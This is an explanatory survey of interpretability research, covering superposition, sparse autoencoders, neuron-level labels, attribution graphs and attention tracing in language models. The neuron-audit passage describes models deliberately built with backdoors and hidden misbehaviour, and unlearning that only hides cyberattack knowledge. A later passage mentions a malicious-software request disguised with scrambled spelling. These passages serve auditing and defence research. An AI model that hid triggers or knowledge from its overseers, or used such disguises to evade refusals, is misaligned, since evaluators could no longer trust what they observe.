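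| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Values read back for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network recovers each feature perfectly when it occurs alone, and makes an error only when two occur together. If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, two occur together in about three inputs out of 10,000. The network has therefore gained a third feature while making only rare errors. But the first neuron now responds to all three features, and nobody could work out its role from its activations alone.

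Random directions overlap less as the number of neurons grows. Two of them overlap by about 0.3 in a space of 10 neurons and by about 0.01 in a space of 5,000, where 1 means they are identical. A large network could therefore hold a very large number of features, as long as only a few are active at a time.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, in a network with two features and two neurons, the first feature might activate both neurons while the second raises one neuron's activation and lowers the other's. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of several possible explanations for observed polysemanticity other than superposition. Another is that the network doesn't represent some features as directions at all.

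### Training a second network to find the features

If the features are directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to rewrite the activations $a$ at one place in a model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It first computes a list of feature activations and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W a+b),\qquad \hat a=c+f_1d_1+f_2d_2+\dots+f_md_m$$

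Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $m$ is usually much larger than the number of activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\,(f_1+f_2+\dots+f_m)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active. The tutorial *Mechanistic Interpretability & Sparse Autoencoders* points out that without such a penalty or limit, the features could be as tangled as the neurons.

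The example with three features shows how the penalty helps. When B is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that contains B's own direction needs one feature with a value of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary that contains only the directions of the separate neurons needs values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. Both rebuild the activations exactly, so training favors the first because its penalty is smaller. A person or a language model then has to name each feature by looking at what activates it.

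The method produced many features that people could name. On InceptionV1, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that it found curve detectors missing from the set researchers had identified among the neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. In the same year, Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. According to *i am the golden gate bridge*, the nearest features in the dictionary were for other things in and around San Francisco. When researchers turned the bridge feature up far beyond its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code, and turning it up made the model report errors in code that had none. These interventions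 are better evidence than a list of matching texts because they show that the feature affects what the model does.

### Where the autoencoders disappointed

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones at one layer, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He suspects that many people overlooked this because papers report the rise in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements take the most computing power. Studying several layers at once requires several autoencoders, which may worsen the predictions further.

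The features may also not belong to the model. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotions, because they had deliberately left out a statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists similar results for neural networks. Several kinds of method, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is possibly because text itself consists of many sparse features, which a random network passes on largely intact. An autoencoder would then find real patterns in the data that the model may not use. A score is seriously undermined if a trained network does no better on it than a random one, but this doesn't refute the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which changed a trained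 model's behaviour.

Autoencoders also did badly in practical comparisons. According to the Stanford commentary *Methodological disaster zone*, they did worse than even simple methods on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering it with them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from trying to recognise prompts with harmful intent from a model's activations. The team's baseline, a linear probe (a logistic regression on the activations), worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Probes limited to a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes with about twenty features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

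DeepMind's test used a task with labelled examples, and a probe can use any direction that separates them. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage because it learns its dictionary without information about the task. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering things that nobody thought to label. But if the model had one clean feature for harmful intent and the autoencoder had found it, that feature alone should have been enough to detect such intent.

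Meanwhile, the assumption that neurons are much worse than learned features began to look doubtful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations using neurons can be as short as those using autoencoder features.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the examples that convinced many people of superposition. He had helped to publish those examples as a researcher at OpenAI.

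The most famous example is the neuron for cats and cars. A summary by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), describes a new interpretation of it. Researchers used to study such a neuron by having a program compute the picture that activates it most. Because the training photographs contain many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the computed pictures whether or not the neuron responded to them. Cammarata's team kept the program closer to how real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what drives the neuron below zero. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, the front of a car, or the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels drive it below zero.

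The second example was a set of connections that appeared to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. After tracing the signals and switching off connections, Cammarata's team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is useful for recognising cars as well as dogs. Cammarata had earlier thought that the car feature was stored among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. He found no later neuron that recovers it, and he knows of no other published example of this kind.

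Cammarata proposes that neurons come to respond to several features through what he calls recursive generalization, rather than arbitrary packing. A neuron starts with one role and acquires related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final combination looks strange, but someone who watched the neuron develop can explain each step. Under superposition, it should hardly matter which features share a neuron as long as they seldom occur together, so the two theories predict different histories for a neuron. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least readable neurons he could find, and saw that they had expanded to related features.

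### The improved InceptionV1 and the audit of Qwen3-32B

Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this more to the network's design than to a shortage of neurons. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that engineers had introduced since 2014 to make deep layers learn better. Based on improved pictures of what activates each neuron, he judges 99 to 100 percent of the new version's last-layer neurons to be easily interpretable.

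Trained versions of the network that differ in size by a factor of 300 were all broadly readable. In a small one, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a difficulty for the idea that networks start to represent unrelated things with the same neuron when they run out of neurons, because smaller networks should then be harder to read.

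For language models the evidence is less direct. The neurons that Cammarata examined there are those between the attention steps. In most current models, such a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input $x$ after passing one of them, the gate, through Swish:

$$\text{activation}=\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\times(u\cdot x)$$

If the gate's sum is 2, Swish gives 1.76. The activation is then 5.3 if the other sum is 3, and −5.3 if the other sum is −3. If the gate's sum is strongly negative, Swish is close to zero and so is the activation. Because a neuron can be strongly active in either direction, Cammarata counts its positive and negative activations separately and calls them the neuron's two poles.

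Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He says the percentages depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts and which uses the auditor treats as the same job. In small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97 percent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He warns against treating any such score as precise and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

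The contrast with OpenAI's figure of 1.7 percent is therefore not a fair measure of progress. OpenAI asked whether a short description accounted for most of the variation in a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether a pole has one main job. A neuron with one job on each side may look polysemantic under the older way of counting, but under his it becomes two poles with one main job each. The model, the tools and the question have all changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from each.

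### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, also look at how the neuron affects the model's output. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. A neuron contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector $w$. Whatever activates the neuron, it can only add or subtract a multiple of $w$.

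To translate $w$ into words, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation. A program nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and records how the last layer changes in response. Averaging over many texts gives a table $J_\ell$ of that layer's typical influence. With $U$, the table that the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for each token, the neuron's effect on the scores is roughly

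$$U J_\ell\, w$$

The neuron makes the tokens with the highest scores more likely. The scores are average gradients, so they describe small changes well but large ones less reliably, and they may not fit a particular text.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a neuron's output matters. It is active when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when a prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". (The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector.) An automated description based on when the neuron is active doesn't mention anything that the two topics have in common, and someone who looked only at the inputs would have called the neuron polysemantic.

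Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This removes one reason for calling neurons unreadable, but it doesn't directly test Cammarata's 90 percent, because it counts cases rather than neurons and covers only the output. To describe a neuron's role, we also need to know what activates it. If we know only that a neuron adds "John", we can't predict whether it will be active on a new prompt.

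They also tested whether an output vector means the same thing in different layers by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Earlier work had suggested instead that each layer has its own coding, which would make a label found in one layer useless in the next.

### Facts that many neurons share

Another argument against interpreting individual neurons is that models seem to spread each fact over many of them, in which case each neuron's part of the fact might be unrecognisable on its own. Shone and Dunlap tested this by changing neurons until a model got a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, so the facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that several readable paths lead to the same answer.

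A network can retain a fact after losing any one neuron, even though each neuron has a role that people can name. Similarly, a smoke alarm that needs only one of its two detectors still works if either one fails.

This also bears on how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who wrote a response to Cammarata's essay, thinks that language models perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and that neurons with one meaning each can't do this. He expects networks to use the same neurons for many computations at once, which he distinguishes from storing many features in the same space. Another possibility is that models encode facts in combinations of readable neurons. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to at least two facts by adding one name. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs,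 so combinations could in principle encode many more facts than there are neurons. It is not yet known whether models can keep that many combinations from interfering with each other. Shone and Dunlap showed that the neurons are related to a fact, but not exactly how they produce it.

### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

If the labels are right, they should help in choosing neurons for a task. Shone and Dunlap tested this on openly available models in their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, with no further training, based on the texts that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens words.

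Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also done worse than such classifiers in DeepMind's test. The result for neurons is more encouraging mainly because they need no extra training, whereas an autoencoder needs a long training run first. Researchers can also steer a model, changing what it writes by adding a vector to the residual stream. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for this as vectors from trained methods.

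They then compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, using models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others had begun to behave badly across many tasks after training on a narrow one, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. According to Shone and Dunlap, further training reuses functions the neurons already had, which would explain why labels for the original model remain useful.

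The last test concerned "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, by a mechanism that resembles a backdoor. A developer who only asked the model questions might not notice the difference. This seems the most valuable application, because the neurons give information that the model's ordinary answers don't.

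An auditor needs only a few informative neurons to succeed at these tasks, and a model with millions could provide them even if most of its neurons couldn't be interpreted. The tests therefore support the claim that neurons are useful more strongly than any claim about what percentage of them have one job.

### What counts as one thing

Whether a neuron has "one main job" is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. We could call that one job with offshoots or several jobs. Cammarata thinks that why things share a neuron matters more than how many do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise write that whether a neuron has one job can depend on what one takes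 to be a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron can also appear to have a second, unrelated job because the tool used to study it is poor. Cammarata's team found that the *Titanic* neuron was often active where the next word was "boat". The tool analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect this connection. This is a good reason to distrust reports of unrelated jobs, but a sufficiently inventive person or language model can find a link between almost any two things. An after-the-fact story about how a neuron came to respond to one topic after another is hard to refute. It becomes convincing only if someone checks it against copies of the network saved at different points in training, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, or uses it to predict activations on new texts.

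The result also depends on how far down the list of activations we look. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and 0.5 on one token in ten. An auditor would notice the strong activations. But they contribute only 0.01 to the neuron's mean squared activation, while the weak ones contribute 0.025, so a perfect description of the strong activations would leave most of the total unexplained. Heimersheim worries that the examples with the highest activations suggest a plausible but incomplete description. Cammarata replies that weaker activations have less effect on the model. An auditor can test this by switching off the weaker activations and measuring how the model's output changes, and a label that covers only the strong activations should come with such a test.

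The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what happens on random words, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, the instructions that companies give their models, and prompts designed to break safety rules. People want to understand models largely to anticipate how they might behave in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron that seems to have a clear role on ordinary text may do something else. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps us predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

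In mixture-of-experts models, the data can make neurons look tidy. The router decides which tokens reach each expert, so a neuron in an expert that receives mostly numbers will have numbers at the top of its list whatever it computes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which is mainly about how many neurons a model needs for one token, tested this by sorting tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router, so much of their tidiness came from the sorting. This objection doesn't apply to the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B, which has no router, but it does matter for Cammarata's remark that mixture-of-experts models look about the same. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent.

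### Whether superposition is still needed

According to Leiphone, Cammarata tested superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining it from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information can't bypass it. The ten neurons remained interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. One responded to curves and loops of every orientation, where the original network had used ten separate curve detectors.

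Heimersheim objects that superposition needs many neurons and shouldn't have been expected with ten. The arithmetic supports him, because random directions in a ten-neuron layer overlap by about 0.3, which would cause a lot of interference between features. The overlap shrinks as neurons are added, and an overlap of 0.01 causes little interference. The experiment is evidence that networks with very few neurons don't always use superposition, but it can't rule out superposition in a layer with thousands. Cammarata's models of different sizes are better evidence on this question, though they classify images and don't have to store facts about the world.

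Cammarata also compared neurons with the features that autoencoders find. According to a summary in Africa (2026), *David Africa's Shortform*, the autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons already in the network. If this holds in large language models, much of the effort to train autoencoders has gone into recovering units that researchers could have read directly. It would also explain why Arora and colleagues found neurons no worse than autoencoder features.

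Both sides may be partly right, because superposition could occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Compression is more useful in the stream. In Qwen3-32B, the stream has 5,120 numbers at each token, while every layer has 25,600 neurons that read from it and write to it, so the neurons' output vectors can't all point in completely separate directions. But if the neurons used superposition too, she argues, the interference would add up to too much noise. If she is right, we could label neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the features that overlap in the stream.

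Attention is a further gap. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic, and tidy neurons wouldn't change that.

### From labels to an explanation

Even if every neuron had a correct label, most of the work of understanding the network would remain. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research series, one researcher recalled having seen superposition as the most important open problem, followed by how to get from understandable pieces to an understanding of the whole model.

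Even in a tiny network, researchers can describe the parts correctly without understanding the whole algorithm. In the dispute about permutations, two teams correctly described the neurons but not how they work together.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and so about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles are not yet understood, that is 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and nobody knows whether they are unimportant. A neuron can also influence any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which gives about 1.3 trillion pairs, and the labels for the other poles don't show which of these connections matter for a given prompt.

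## Tracing the part of a language model that works on one input

A decision tree with a million questions uses only twenty of them to diagnose any one patient. If a language model similarly used only a small part of its network for each token, researchers could explain a single output without sorting through the trillions of possible connections between the model's neurons.

### How many neurons one token needs

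In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues measured the size of this part in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. In each layer, the router sends a token to experts with a total of 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. Doing this in every layer raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If the loss was 2 beforehand, the probability the model assigns to the correct next token would typically fall by about 6 percent.

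They also tested whether people could describe what these neurons do. For each neuron, they looked at which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, which saw only the description, had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

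- It could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these estimates in place of a neuron that the researchers had switched off repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

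Even a vague description would do well on random text, which seldom has anything to do with Colorado, so the 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Predicting which passages about Denver leave the neuron inactive would be harder. The new texts are better evidence, since a description has to be right about something to produce a record activation, but they don't show that the description covers everything that activates the neuron.

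All of these results come from one model. Later that month, inneratom-ai asked how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same 2.9 percent. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that they have no router and every neuron processes every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high:

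| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of activations matters more than their share of the total to a person who wants to follow the calculation. On a ten-token prompt, the largest Gemma 3 would need nearly three million activations, which would take 33 days to read at one per second.

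The figure of 320 neurons also excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12 percent, which is still a small part of the model.

Using bigger parts reduces their number. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and proposed treating a whole expert as one unit with one higher-level task. The difference between the neurons may come partly from how the router sorts inputs, as with the tidy neurons in the previous section.

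An explanation has to show how the active neurons affect each other as well as list them, however few there are.

### How to build an attribution graph

The best-known method for tracing the part of a language model that works on one input comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output token.

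They begin by replacing the neurons with features that are easier to read. To do this they train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a calculation: it takes what a layer's neurons read and predicts what they will write. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features $a^\ell$ and the predicted output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell}D^{k\to\ell}a^k$$

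JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because the sum over $k$ lets a feature contribute to its own layer and every later one. As with an autoencoder, training penalises both errors and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

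The researchers then run the original model on the prompt and record two things: how much attention each token pays to each earlier token, and the numbers by which normalisation divides the activations. They hold both constant. As in Golden's frozen formulas for transformers, this removes most of what made the calculation non-linear. The only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the total input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is a plain sum over earlier features $s$:

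$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Each term is an arrow in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that makes the model write "Austin". The "Texas" feature then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the "Austin" feature, just as sugar intake contributed 1.6 to the log-odds in the diabetes model.

The transcoder's predictions are not perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with the transcoder in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half of the time. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with no more than 80 percent confidence. So for each prompt they add error terms, which are the differences between the neurons' outputs and the transcoder's predictions. These corrections make every activation and output match the original, so the match is no evidence that the graph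 is right. An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, so nobody can use the graph to trace where the error came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It ignores the signs of the arrows and scales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these numbers, $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two arrows, $A^3$ along paths of three, and the total is

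$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

where $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For instance, if "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40 percent of the input to "say Austin", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2 on "say Austin". The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

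| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error terms or discarded nodes. A graph small enough to read quickly omits a substantial part of the calculation. The researchers simplify it further by grouping features with similar roles by hand. For example, the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", activates three different features for the word "digital". Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group the three features together.

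Finally, the graph has to pass a test in the original model, because it describes a substitute model's calculation. The researchers set a group of features to the opposite of its normal value and check whether the other groups and the output change as expected from the arrows.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could also take these two steps, or it could go straight from Dallas to Austin if the two names appeared together often enough in its training data.

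The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Other arrows run directly from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model write things that weren't capitals.

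For a more demanding test, they changed Dallas to Oakland in the prompt and found the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The answer "Sacramento" would be hard to explain without an internal step that represents the state. The suppression experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the output. Arora and colleagues found further support with a different method. They traced a path from city to state to capital directly among neurons, without a transcoder, and could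 change the answer by steering that path.

### What happens in 36 + 59

Addition is a useful second case because people can check the labels. The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. On one route, features respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so the answer must end in 5. On the others, features represent a sum of about 92. Together, the routes give 95.

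The model needs these intermediate features because no single feature computed directly from the two numbers can respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. Such a feature's total input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. So its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the inputs for the first two pairs are both positive, so that the feature responds to them, the input for at least one of the other two pairs must be positive too.

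When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit matched the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model output 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

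There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot a feature's activation on all of them. From the plots, they found many mistakes in the labels they had chosen by reading examples of text. For example, they had labeled a feature for "6 + 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5, which would also respond to 7 + 8. Most features have no such list of inputs. The researchers point out that the many slightly different features involved in refusing a request must be much harder to label.

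### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A trained reader can spot the main steps in a good graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments that test it. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to analyze. Each graph explains one output token, so at an hour per graph, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about half a working year.

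The error terms measure what remains unexplained. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model. In one representative graph for the smaller model, features supplied 80 percent of the input to the important nodes, but error accumulates along a path, and only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The errors are worse on unusual prompts. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal, although people would like to understand cases like this.

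The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is that something switched these features off, but the graph leaves them out. Researchers can find the missing features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", provided they already suspect that familiarity matters.

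The transcoder may also produce the right activations through different steps than the model uses. In an analogy about capitals, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to strengthen each other over several layers when each layer had its own transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, which makes the graph shorter but hides the interaction between the two groups of features if the model does work that way.

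Ameisen and colleagues tested this more generally by disturbing features and comparing the effects with the predictions. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. One layer after a disturbance, the substitute and the original had changed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The differences grew with each later layer, and the predicted size of the effect could be badly wrong. So an arrow between nearby layers deserves more trust than a claim about layers far apart.

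### Why attention looked where it did

Freezing attention keeps the arithmetic simple, but it sometimes removes the step that needs explaining. For example, when a prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". This explains very little, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

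Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a quantity from the token that is looking by a quantity from the token it might look at. If we write both tokens as sums of features, the product becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}+\text{terms for biases and errors}$$

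Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features on the two tokens, and $m_{ij}$ is the head's weight for that pair of features. Ranking the terms shows which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

In the example, the heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only for the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and gave other typical names for an aunt. The researchers had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because later heads take over when one stops attending. The two smoke detectors posed the same problem, since removing one had no visible effect.

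The method also gave a better explanation of the model's answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The old graph showed only that the model wrote "B" because it attended to option B. The new one shows that some heads attend to 1945 because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. The graph still doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hide that part.

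These gains came with drawbacks. To separate the contributions of different heads, Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, effects that pass through the neurons are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the given prompt. The sum also explains a head's score for one token, but the head's attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other tokens.

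Other work has made the method easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library for drawing such graphs for openly available models. The models that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, lists for the library are small, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built their own versions.

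The neuron results from 2026 may remove the need for a transcoder. Tracing the model's own neurons avoids both the compute needed to train a transcoder and the risk that it might work differently from the original model. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. This result is at odds with Ameisen and colleagues, who had found neurons substantially worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but the two teams selected neurons differently. Ameisen's team dropped every neuron below a fixed activation, while Arora's ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output, which seems a fairer way to choose them for one prompt.

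### Translating activations into text

Reading a graph takes practice, so some researchers train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. It answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. To train one, researchers need activations for which they know the answer. They often get these from conversations in which an instruction fixed some property in advance, for example that the assistant will bring up quantum mechanics. Training the oracle beforehand to reproduce the words that came just before the activation also helps.

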